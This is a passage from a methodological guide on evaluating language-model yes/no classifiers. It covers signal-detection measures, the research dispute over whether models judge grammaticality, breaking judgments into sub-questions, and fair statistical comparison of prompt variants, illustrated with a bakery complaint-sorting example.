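A model with d' = 2 could therefore go from 74% to 92% without getting any better at telling the cases apart. Guessing scores 50% in both formats, so an evaluator who only checks the chance level would miss this. Matched pairs can raise the score further, because two items that differ in only one respect are easier to compare than two random ones.

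### Can language models recognise bad grammar?

A dispute between two groups of researchers shows how much replacing the question can change the result. Linguists often study grammar by asking people whether sentences are acceptable. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models (ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3) the same kind of question to find out whether they had learned rules of grammar as people do.

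The study used 40 grammatical and 40 ungrammatical sentences covering eight grammatical phenomena, such as adjective order. Models were asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. They were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time, and they often changed their answer when the question was repeated. Eighty people judged the same sentences and were much better than the models at rejecting the ungrammatical ones.

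Because half the sentences were grammatical, the published figures are enough to work out the hit and false-alarm rates:

hit rate = accuracy + share of yes answers − 0.5

false-alarm rate = share of yes answers − accuracy + 0.5

| Model | Accuracy | Yes answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 83.5% |
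| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |

The lean towards yes explains only part of the poor accuracy. These rates give a d' of about 0.4 to 0.6, so even the best threshold would have raised accuracy to only about 59% to 63%. The models' answers to this question barely distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar. The model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means, and it might not know this even if it uses grammar well, just as a person can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules.

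They measured the models' knowledge of grammar without asking whether sentences were grammatical. For each sentence in the original study, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. They then calculated the probability that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to each sentence, and counted a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence was more probable. The models were right on all or nearly all of the pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People had also done poorly on those sentences, with 47.1% accuracy. The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the more likely people were to call that sentence grammatical.

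Hu and Levy (2023) had earlier found a similar gap in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, which compared the two methods on six models, including davinci2 and davinci3. Comparing sentence probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking about grammar. Questions that showed both sentences worked better than questions about one sentence, at least for models that scored above chance. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar does not show that it lacks the grammatical knowledge.

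Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also found that the original study had given models and people slightly different tasks. People had to press C for correct or N for incorrect, while the models could reply freely. When the researchers gave the models the same instruction as the people, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model they tested except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then scored higher than people. Davinci3 also lost its bias but stayed near chance, which is consistent with its low score on the direct question coming mainly from difficulty telling correct from incorrect.

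### The charge of a double standard

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that Hu et al. had replaced the test with an easier one. People had judged each sentence alone, while the models only had to prefer one sentence to another. Hu et al. had no human data on the paired task, and more than half of their sentences were new. Leivada et al. also criticised the scoring. When one model responded "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu et al. counted the final C as a correct answer.

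Their strongest evidence came from testing the probabilities of single sentences. If probability measures grammaticality, they argued, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found was right only 58% of the time for davinci3 and 60% for davinci2, about the same as the models' answers to the original question.

The first group had also anticipated the objection that the models might not understand the question. They argued that if researchers can dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes the related point that a model passes a test on sentence pairs even if its preference for the grammatical sentence is tiny.

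Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer an explanation for the failed cut-off. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on whether it is grammatical. In their simple model, m is the message, ε is the chance of making an error and K is the number of possible errors:

probability without an error ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

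probability with one particular error ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The message cancels out, so the grammatical sentence is more probable than its partner whatever the two sentences mean. Sentences with different messages have no such guarantee. In an invented example, K/ε is 1,000:

| Message | Without an error | With an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |
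| Rare | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²³ |

In both matched pairs, the message without an error is more probable. But no probability cut-off can separate the two columns, because the common message with an error is ten million times as probable as the rare message without one. Similarly, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge."

Larger tests fit the theory. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of pairs, but on unpaired sentences the AUC was at most 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. A probability cut-off that fails to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model is insensitive to grammar. But the theory also supports part of the first group's argument, because people can judge a sentence by itself and sentence probability is a poor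 way to do so.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe on the internal representations of six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probe learned to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies damaged by adding, deleting or shuffling words. On standard English grammar tests, it separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than sentence probability did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, which suggests that it was not just detecting odd meanings.

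The probe trained on English also worked on other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUC on six languages ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for sentence probability. So the model's activations contain information about grammar that its sentence probabilities only partly reflect. But these scores are far from perfect, and they don't show that the model uses this information when it answers a question.

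The first group later got a much better result with its original question. In September 2023, for *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 about four of the eight phenomena. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which, given its overall accuracy, implies that it rejected about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. The researchers say it lacked the earlier models' bias towards yes, but it still said yes to about 63% of sentences, though only half were grammatical. Its d' was about 1.9, far above that of the 2023 study's models. The sentences had been online before the test, so ChatGPT-4 may have seen them in training.

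Each group was right about part of the evidence. The 2023 study showed that three models answered a direct question badly, but a model can do that and still have learned some grammar. The probability comparisons showed that two of those models were sensitive to the grammatical features in question. They did not show that either model could judge a single sentence as people do.

### Yes/no questions scored in pairs

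The second group in the dispute changed both the question and the scoring. To separate the two changes, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) kept the yes/no question but scored sentences in pairs in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*. They asked the model about each sentence alone, then counted a pair as correct if the model gave Yes a higher probability for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. The model could therefore say Yes to both sentences and still get the pair right.

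On BLiMP, an English test with 67,000 sentence pairs, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B scored 88.9% with this method, close to the 88.6% from a majority vote of 20 people. The same model scored 81.9% when asked to choose between sentences A and B, and 77.1% when its sentence probabilities were compared. So the yes/no question had produced good evidence about grammar, which a fixed threshold could have hidden. Instruction training seems to matter, because the base version of Llama-3-70B scored only 73.6% with the yes/no question, below the 79.6% from its sentence probabilities.

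A test of newer models found the opposite ranking. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The task was to judge which word a sentence should stress. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd.

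Pasternak's rule for yes/no answers also compares the two sentences. It counts a pair as correct when:

log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

Moving the No terms to the other sides turns this into a requirement that the good sentence have a larger logit margin than the bad one, so a constant lean towards Yes cancels out. Choosing between two sentences still generally worked better than the yes/no question, especially in the larger models. The three best results came from paired choices: 95.3% and 91.7% for Gemma 4 31B with two prompts, and 91.3% for Qwen3.5 27B. So replacing a yes/no question can still help recent models, and the threshold can't always be the reason.

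The difference in results is probably due in part to the tasks. Most errors in BLiMP are visible in a single sentence, as in "These casseroles disgusts Kayla." In Pasternak's task, both sentences are correct English and only the context makes one better, so it may be unclear what "acceptable" means until the model sees the alternative. The studies also ordered the options differently. Ide and colleagues showed each pair in one random order, and a preference for one letter lowered some of their A/B scores. Pasternak used both orders and combined the results, which cancels a constant preference for A or B.

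Paired choices were also much more accurate than sentence probabilities in the larger Gemma 4 models. Pasternak suggests that models rarely write words in capitals or bold without a reason, so the probability of such sentences is a noisy measure. To test this, he marked the stressed word with random symbols instead, as in "$:#swam#:$". Accuracy generally fell, but less for paired choices than for sentence probabilities.

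Two methods with similar accuracy may not measure the same ability. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared questions about grammar with sentence probabilities in 21 open models. Probabilities were more accurate in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and questions were more accurate in larger ones. But the two methods often gave different results for the same sentence pair, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Pasternak compares the difference between the methods to that between understanding a sentence and producing one.

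The right replacement question depends on how people will use the model. The bakery's messages arrive one at a time, without a known non-complaint to compare each one against. A high score on pairs would show that the model can tell complaints from other messages, but the bakery would still need a threshold for deciding which messages to treat as complaints.

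## Breaking the judgment into steps

The bakery has to judge each message by itself, but the judgment can be split into smaller questions or written steps that the model works through before giving a verdict. This is called decomposition. It has three main forms, and the message about the late cake ("The cake arrived on Tuesday. The party was on Sunday.") can serve as an example for each.

In free reasoning, the prompt asks the model to think before it answers but doesn't specify the steps. The model might write that the cake came after the party, that a party cake is useless by then, and that the customer is therefore probably complaining. It then answers Yes.

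In a fixed sequence, the prompt sets the steps in advance. The bakery could tell the model to extract the delivery day and the day the customer needed the order, compare them, and answer Yes if the delivery came later. The model extracts Tuesday and Sunday, but the comparison is hard because the message doesn't say which Tuesday. If the model puts both days in the same week, the cake appears to have come five days early and the rule gives No.

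The third form uses sub-questions, such as "Did the order arrive late?", "Was anything wrong with the goods?" and "Does the customer want money back?" Here the answers might be Yes, No and No. The message would then be correctly classified as a complaint if the rule requires only one Yes, but missed if it requires two. The bakery could also train a small classifier on labelled messages to learn how much each answer should count.

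Breaking the judgment into steps can help by making the model retrieve facts it would otherwise ignore, by giving it more computation, or by making the rule for the verdict explicit. Each added step can also introduce errors.

### Knowing both numbers and choosing wrongly

A model can know the facts that settle a question and still answer it wrongly. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on comparison questions, such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including building height and chilli pepper heat. Each pair of items appeared in 12 prompts, using six wordings with the two names in both orders.

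In separate prompts, the models gave a number for each of the two items. For every model, comparing these numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than the model's direct choice between the items. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than chance.

The comparison somewhat favoured the numbers, because the researchers asked for each number in three ways and kept the model's most confident reply. But the model's direct choices also often contradicted its own numbers, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

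Lehmann and colleagues found that three surface cues influenced the choice: the order of the names, their popularity as measured by page views, and their co-occurrence with words such as "longest" in ordinary text. Popularity mattered because models tended to treat famous things as bigger.

These cues often point to the correct answer. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is so tall. The researchers therefore built a subset in which each cue was right exactly half the time, independently of the others. For each cue, they divided the model's accuracy when the cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong, so a ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect.

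| What pointed to the right answer | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | The strongest cue in every model, almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | About 1.5 in the largest models |

A ratio of 2 is a large effect. A model with an overall accuracy of 54% would be right 72% of the time with the names in its preferred order and 36% of the time with them reversed. Asking in both orders, as Pasternak did, would cancel a constant order preference without breaking the judgment into steps.

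Larger models made better choices, but not always because their numbers were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but made worse choices. For the smallest models, a simple statistical model that used only the surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. The largest models' choices tended to match their numbers when these were accurate or far apart, and to match the cues otherwise. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern.

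The researchers then let three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, reason for up to 1,024 tokens before choosing. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average. Agreement between the models' choices and their own numbers rose by about as much but stayed well below 100%. In many transcripts, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Free reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that the retrieved facts determine the verdict, but a fixed sequence of steps does if a program makes the final comparison.

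### What written steps add

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. It can use intermediate results it has already written down when computing later tokens, so a longer reply allows a longer chain of calculation. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve some problems without such intermediate steps.

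In their own experiment, written steps helped the model only when it had to combine several facts. A program generated logs in which many users joined and left projects, and the model had to choose the option that listed one user's projects at the end. When the answer depended on two or more changes, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, scored 77% by forced choice among the option letters and 96% when it reasoned first. When the answer depended on only one change, the model scored 100% both ways.

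Asking for steps helps little if the model can't write them. When Yang and colleagues asked Jev, which returns only probabilities, to think step by step, its accuracy rose from 80% to 81% on items with two or more changes and stayed at 61% on items with sixteen changes.

Deleting the other users' entries from the log raised Jev's accuracy on those sixteen-change items to 100%. Extracting the relevant entries first evidently helps, but here the researchers did that part of the task for the model.

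Many everyday classification items need no written steps. After removing items with unreliable labels, Yang and colleagues also tested 738 items from existing benchmarks, including yes/no questions. Qwen3.8-27B answered 646 of them correctly without writing anything first. Jev scored 97.5% on these 646 items and 74% on the other 92.

### Learning how to combine the answers

Sub-questions show what a verdict is based on, but someone has to decide how to combine the answers. In *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*, Muric, Delay and Minton (2024) trained a classifier to do this. One of their tasks was to tell from medical records whether a patient speaks English, which records seldom state directly. ICE-T asks this primary question along with four secondary yes/no questions written by GPT-4, such as whether the patient has needed an interpreter or has filled in forms in English.

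The method turns Yes into 1, No into 0 and Unknown into 0.5. If the five answers for a patient are Unknown, No, Yes, Yes and Unknown, they become the list (0.5, 0, 1, 1, 0.5). A small classifier, trained on records with known labels, converts each list into a verdict.

Across 17 binary tasks in the 2024 paper, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 68.3% with the direct question to 84.5% with ICE-T, and GPT-4's rose from 70.0% to 89.2%. The scores are micro F1, which equals accuracy when every item gets exactly one of two labels. GPT-4 went from 23.3% to 96.5% on the English-speaking task but stayed at 84.6% on a task about recognising health advice.

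The comparison was uneven, however, because only ICE-T used labelled examples. A classifier trained on them can learn to reverse an answer that is usually wrong. GPT-4 scored 23.3% on the English-speaking task, far below chance, and swapping its Yes and No answers would have given about 77%.

A classifier can also learn the base rate. With ICE-T, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 96.5% (83 of 86 test records) on each of two other criteria, alcohol abuse and whether patients make their own medical decisions. If 83 of the 86 records belonged to one class, a classifier could get the same score by ignoring the language model's answers and always predicting that class. Muric and colleagues note that some of the criteria were highly imbalanced, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the classifier did this.

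Another of their experiments suggests how much the training contributed. They trained classifiers on GPT-3.5's answers to between one and ten questions. With one question, the average score was about 76%, roughly eight points above the score for the direct question without training. Using all ten raised it to 82%, so more than half of the gain came without combining answers to different questions.

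The main results are probably also a little higher than they would be on new data, because the researchers tried seven types of classifier on each task and reported the one that did best on the test set.

### How errors compound

A fixed rule avoids the need for labels. Suppose a bakery gives refunds only when five conditions all hold, and the model checks each condition separately. It recognises each one with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, which sounds good. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that a valid request passes all five checks is:

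hit rate = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A request that fails exactly one condition gets a wrong Yes if the model misses that failure and correctly accepts the other four conditions:

false-alarm rate = 0.10 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.08

balanced accuracy = (0.77 + 0.92) / 2 ≈ 85%

If a direct question scores 90% on the same requests, the bakery should keep the direct question. It would also need only one call to the model instead of five.

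| Conditions that must all hold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate, one condition failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 93% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 9% | 88% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% | 85% |
| 10 | 60% | 6% | 77% |

In signal detection terms, each check has a d' of about 2.9, while the verdict from five checks has a d' of about 2.1. Requiring all five conditions also biases the system towards No. Requiring only any four of the five would raise the hit rate to 98%, but the system would also accept 83% of the requests that fail one condition.

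A rule that needs only one Yes is biased in the opposite direction, toward Yes. If the bakery checks messages for five kinds of problem with the same error rates, it will catch 97% of the messages that contain exactly one problem, but it will also flag 41% of the messages that contain none (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the same model reads the same text at every step. If it misread the same valid requests each time, the hit rate for five conditions would stay at 95%. Error rates for the separate steps are therefore a poor substitute for testing the final verdict.

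Mistakes can also spread from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues added a one-line summary to their project logs. When the summary was correct, Qwen3.8-27B answered every item correctly without reasoning. When the summary left out the latest change, accuracy fell to 42%, even though the full log was still there. Reasoning raised accuracy with the outdated summary to 83%, so the model often corrected for the omission.

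A forecast can also be broken into steps whose probabilities are multiplied together. In an example by the blogger niplav (2024), someone will bring home bread if they remember it (0.75), the car works (0.99), the bakery is open (0.7) and bread is left (0.9), which gives a probability of 0.47. Critics of this method argue that it gives probabilities that are too low, and niplav expected GPT-4 to do worse with it.

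On 100 real forecasting questions, however, GPT-4 did better when it multiplied factors, with a log score of −0.206 compared with −0.439 for direct estimates (closer to zero is better). But the direct prompt allowed only the probability in the answer, while the other prompt had GPT-4 write out its factors. The extra reasoning may have helped more than the multiplication, as niplav also suspects. Low estimates would also have scored well if most of the events didn't happen.

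### Checking a claim piece by piece

Automated fact-checkers often split a claim into smaller claims and check each one against evidence. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a good reason for this. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, a model judging the whole claim at once can overlook the contradiction because of the strong support for the rest. Checking the parts separately exposes the false one, and the whole claim is then counted as refuted if any part is refuted. A majority vote over the parts would repeat the mistake, because the two supported parts would outvote the third.

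The results are much less consistent than the argument suggests. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared judging claims whole with three ways of splitting them. GPT-4o-mini split the claims, and a second model, the verifier, scored each piece against retrieved evidence. The final verdict was either "Supported" or "Unsupported". The table shows balanced accuracy on claims from Wikipedia (WICE) and on longer ChatGPT replies (FELM).

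| Test set and verifier | Whole text | Best way of splitting | Worst way of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WICE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| WICE, MiniCheck-7B | 80.0% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM, MiniCheck-7B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. They explain this as a trade-off. If A is the verifier's accuracy without other errors, e is the error from retrieving evidence once, and E is the total error from splitting the claim and retrieving evidence for every piece, then:

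gain = A(pieces) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak verifier that scores 70% on whole claims and 85% on pieces gains about six points, since 0.85 × 0.85 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.06. A strong one that scores 88% and 92% loses about five. The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that every such error makes the verdict wrong.

The number of pieces also affects performance. The researchers joined single-sentence claims into longer texts and found that five-sentence texts did best when split into three or four pieces. The F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, rose from 0.75 unsplit to 0.86, then fell to 0.79 with nine pieces. For single sentences, splitting only lowered the score, from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine pieces.

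Some of the damage came from bad splits, in which pieces left out context, contained pronouns that no longer referred to anything, repeated each other or changed the original meaning. When the researchers had a model review and correct the splits, the score for the worst splitting method in the table's last row rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

Part of the effect could also come from a change in threshold. The system combined the pieces' scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight, and answered "Supported" if the result was above 0.5. Three pieces scored 0.9 and one scored 0.2 have a harmonic mean of 0.48, so one doubtful piece is enough to reject the claim. Balanced accuracy at a fixed cut-off can't show whether splitting made the verifier worse at telling true from false or just more likely to answer "Unsupported".

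Splitting a claim into pieces may not be worthwhile if it doesn't improve accuracy, because each piece needs its own check. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's performance but multiplied time and cost by two to four.

### Decomposition in models that already reason

Models that reason before answering may gain less from steps chosen by someone else. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) with Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model from 2025. The model had to label complex rumours from Twitter as true or false, using news articles as evidence. The researchers split each rumour into sub-claims, and human annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the evidence for it.

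| Information given to Qwen3-14B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all its evidence | 60.7% |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 62.6% |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 62.2% |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated | 61.2% |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 65.6% |

For the best result, people had found the right evidence and judged every sub-claim, which is most of the task. When Qwen3-14B labelled the sub-claims itself, with all the evidence repeated for each, balanced accuracy fell to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That test used a smaller set, so the figure is less precise. The model recognised only 31% of the false sub-claims, so it based its final judgments on many wrong labels.

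Two other datasets had no human labels or matched evidence for the sub-claims. Splitting claims lowered balanced accuracy from 74.5% to 71.2% on the dataset covering many subjects and made almost no difference on the one about COVID-19.

*Think Right, Not More* (2025) also found that yes/no sub-questions lowered performance when the system already used several reasoned attempts at each claim. Some sub-questions shifted the reasoning towards side issues. The repeated attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, so the sub-questions added little.

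An evaluator who compares a direct prompt with a stepwise one also needs to check which replies contain steps. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, with their thinking modes switched off or set to the minimum. About 5% of replies to two sets of yes/no questions still contained explicit reasoning, compared with nearly all replies to open-ended mathematics questions.

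The yes/no format made models write fewer reasoning steps. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same mathematics questions in two forms. The model showed reasoning in 87% of its replies to the multiple-choice form, but in only 37% when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Accuracy was almost the same, at 77.8% and 78.9%, although a guess is much more likely to be right with two options. The direct yes/no question may therefore have discouraged steps that would have helped.

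Adding "Think step by step" brought back written reasoning in most of the models. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and usually still answered yes/no questions without it. The instruction in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the model did.

Written reasoning made little difference on the two ordinary yes/no sets. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning cut the share of replies with written reasoning to 0.1%, while accuracy stayed near 85%. When the researchers began the reply for four open models with "The answer is" and an open answer box, average accuracy fell from 84% to 75%. The lack of written reasoning can't explain most of that drop, since the same models lost no accuracy when told to answer directly. The researchers scored only the first box, which some replies left empty or unclosed, so the scoring may explain part of the drop.

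### What reasoning does to the threshold

On harder tasks, reasoning can improve results even in large recent models. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sort astronomical observations into five classes, turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B by 7 to 12 points. On yes/no tasks, a better threshold can't always explain such gains. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, reasoning beat direct answers even when the best possible threshold was applied to them.

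Averages over several models can make it hard to identify why scores changed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports the effect of reasoning on 12 open models that judged whether shapes were symmetrical. The average hit rate stayed at about 50%, while precision, the share of yes answers that are correct, rose from 38% to 54%. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, within the margin of error.

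The paper interprets this as a shift in the yes/no decision rather than better classification. In a single model, however, higher precision with the same hit rate would mean fewer false alarms and therefore higher accuracy. The models must have changed in different ways to produce these three averages, so the evaluator needs each model's hit and false-alarm rates.

Reasoning can also raise a model's accuracy while making it less suited to its task. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied two yes/no tasks: detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that their source documents don't support. Detectors used at scale often need to raise very few false alarms, so they compared hit rates with the threshold set so that at most 1% of harmless items raised an alarm.

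Across the models tested, reasoning generally improved accuracy at the default threshold but lowered the hit rate at the strict one. For a version of Llama-3-8B trained to detect unsafe text, reasoning lowered the hit rate at 1% false alarms from 40.0% to 13.8%.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. As the model wrote its reasoning, the probability of its eventual answer moved towards 0 or 1, even when that answer was wrong. In one case, the probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Once wrong answers look as certain as correct ones, a stricter threshold can't separate them. Jo and colleagues' method of reading the label probabilities after the reasoning has the same drawback if the evaluator wants to move the threshold afterwards. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from with and without reasoning kept most of the accuracy gained from reasoning and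 restored much of the hit rate at low false-alarm rates.

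## How to compare prompt variants fairly

A prompt that breaks a judgment into steps is usually longer than the direct question, contains more information and produces a longer reply. If it scores higher, any of these differences could explain the gain, or it could be luck. To compare two prompts fairly, an evaluator has to keep everything else as similar as possible and check how large a difference chance alone would produce.

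A fair comparison for the bakery uses the same messages for both prompts, including complaints and non-complaints, with the same model, settings and scoring rule. The rule must be able to parse the replies to both prompts, or the comparison will partly measure parsing failures.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) varied the parts of a prompt separately. They tested GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 397 billion parameters. One of their three tasks was binary and asked whether a chat message from an economics experiment contained a promise or only empty talk. The short prompt defined the classes in one line, while the full prompt reproduced the instructions written for human annotators. The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy on 1,494 messages when the prompt included no worked examples. The last column was calculated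 from the published differences.

| Prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Full instructions | 74.2% | 73.0% |

Reasoning added 9.5 points to the short prompt. Someone who compared only the short prompt without reasoning and the full prompt with reasoning could have missed this effect, because the two scored almost the same. Worked examples had a larger effect, adding 16.6 points to the short prompt and 14.0 to the full one, so comparing two prompts that differ in their examples is a poor test of wording.

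Evaluators who test the effect of adding text to a prompt should also control for its length. Çelebi and Penczynski added extra explanation to one version of the instructions and the same amount of irrelevant text to another. Neither addition changed GPT 5.4's accuracy significantly. If both had raised it by the same amount, the explanation would probably not have been the cause. Evaluators should also record how many tokens the model uses for reasoning.

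A good control can show that an obvious explanation is wrong. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions in an exact number of words, which a program can check. The table shows the combined results for nine models, where N is the required number of words.

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
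| A longer positive version | 48.2% |
| A positive version with the number at the end | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

Unlike the instruction in the first row, the one in the last row is worded negatively and also puts the number at the end. It scored 21 points lower than the first, but only 2.9 points lower than a positive instruction that also puts the number at the end. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore exaggerate the effect of negative wording.

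The variants also have to ask for the same thing. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded 100 medical exam questions for five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The conclusion reports that changes in sentence structure lowered accuracy from about 98–99% to 93–95%, but the matching figures in the results are response rates, defined as the share of valid responses. The rewording could also change a question's meaning, as in one example that replaces "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) with "stethoscope". The drop is therefore weak evidence that harmless rewording makes models less accurate.

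### Testing the items that change

Suppose the bakery's old prompt is right on 140 of 200 messages and its new prompt is right on 150 of the same 200. Each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, so a five-point gap would be unconvincing if the scores came from unrelated sets of messages. Because both prompts classified the same messages, only the messages that one prompt got right and the other got wrong help to show which is better.

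McNemar's test, which Çelebi and Penczynski used throughout, considers only the items on which exactly one prompt is right. If b is the number that only the old prompt gets right, and c the number that only the new one gets right:

test statistic = (c − b)² / (b + c)

If the prompts were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time.

| Only the old prompt right | Only the new prompt right | Test statistic |
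|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 40 | 1.4 |

The new prompt classifies ten more messages correctly in each row, but only the first row is good evidence that it is better. In the second row, so many answers changed in both directions that a net gain of ten could easily be due to chance.

On a yes/no task, the evaluator should also run the test separately on cases where the correct answer is yes and cases where it is no, to catch a prompt that only changes how readily the model says yes.

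An evaluator who compares many variants will find some statistically significant differences by chance. Çelebi and Penczynski therefore required a p-value below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. Zhan and colleagues used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows.

### How often answers change anyway

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. When two words are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which one the model outputs. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8–12% of classifications changed over 30 to 50 runs of the same prompt.

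Finding that a new wording changes 10% of answers means little by itself. The evaluator also needs to repeat the original prompt, to see how often answers change by chance, and to run a few paraphrases that keep its meaning, to see how often they change under any rewording. In *BiAxisBias*, about 4% of answers changed between repeats and 7% between paraphrases. By those rates, a reframing that changed 8% of answers would have had little more effect than a paraphrase, while one that changed 20% would probably have had an effect beyond that of rewording alone.

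Çelebi and Penczynski paraphrased their prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back into English. Without worked examples, this changed accuracy by less than one point in all four models. With the short prompt, reasoning raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 9.5 points, much larger than any of these changes from paraphrasing.

Repeated answers can vary much more when a model compares two good options. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each chose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict. Each model was completely consistent on eight or ten of the questions, but departed from its majority more than 20% of the time on eight others. Some of this variation may come from the order of the two answers, which also changed at random between runs. At temperature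 0, average disagreement with the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan then tried a second judging prompt on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions for each of two models). In the main experiment, a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time, so chance would probably explain only one or two of the five changes. The second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a paraphrase, and those instructions could have caused the other changes.

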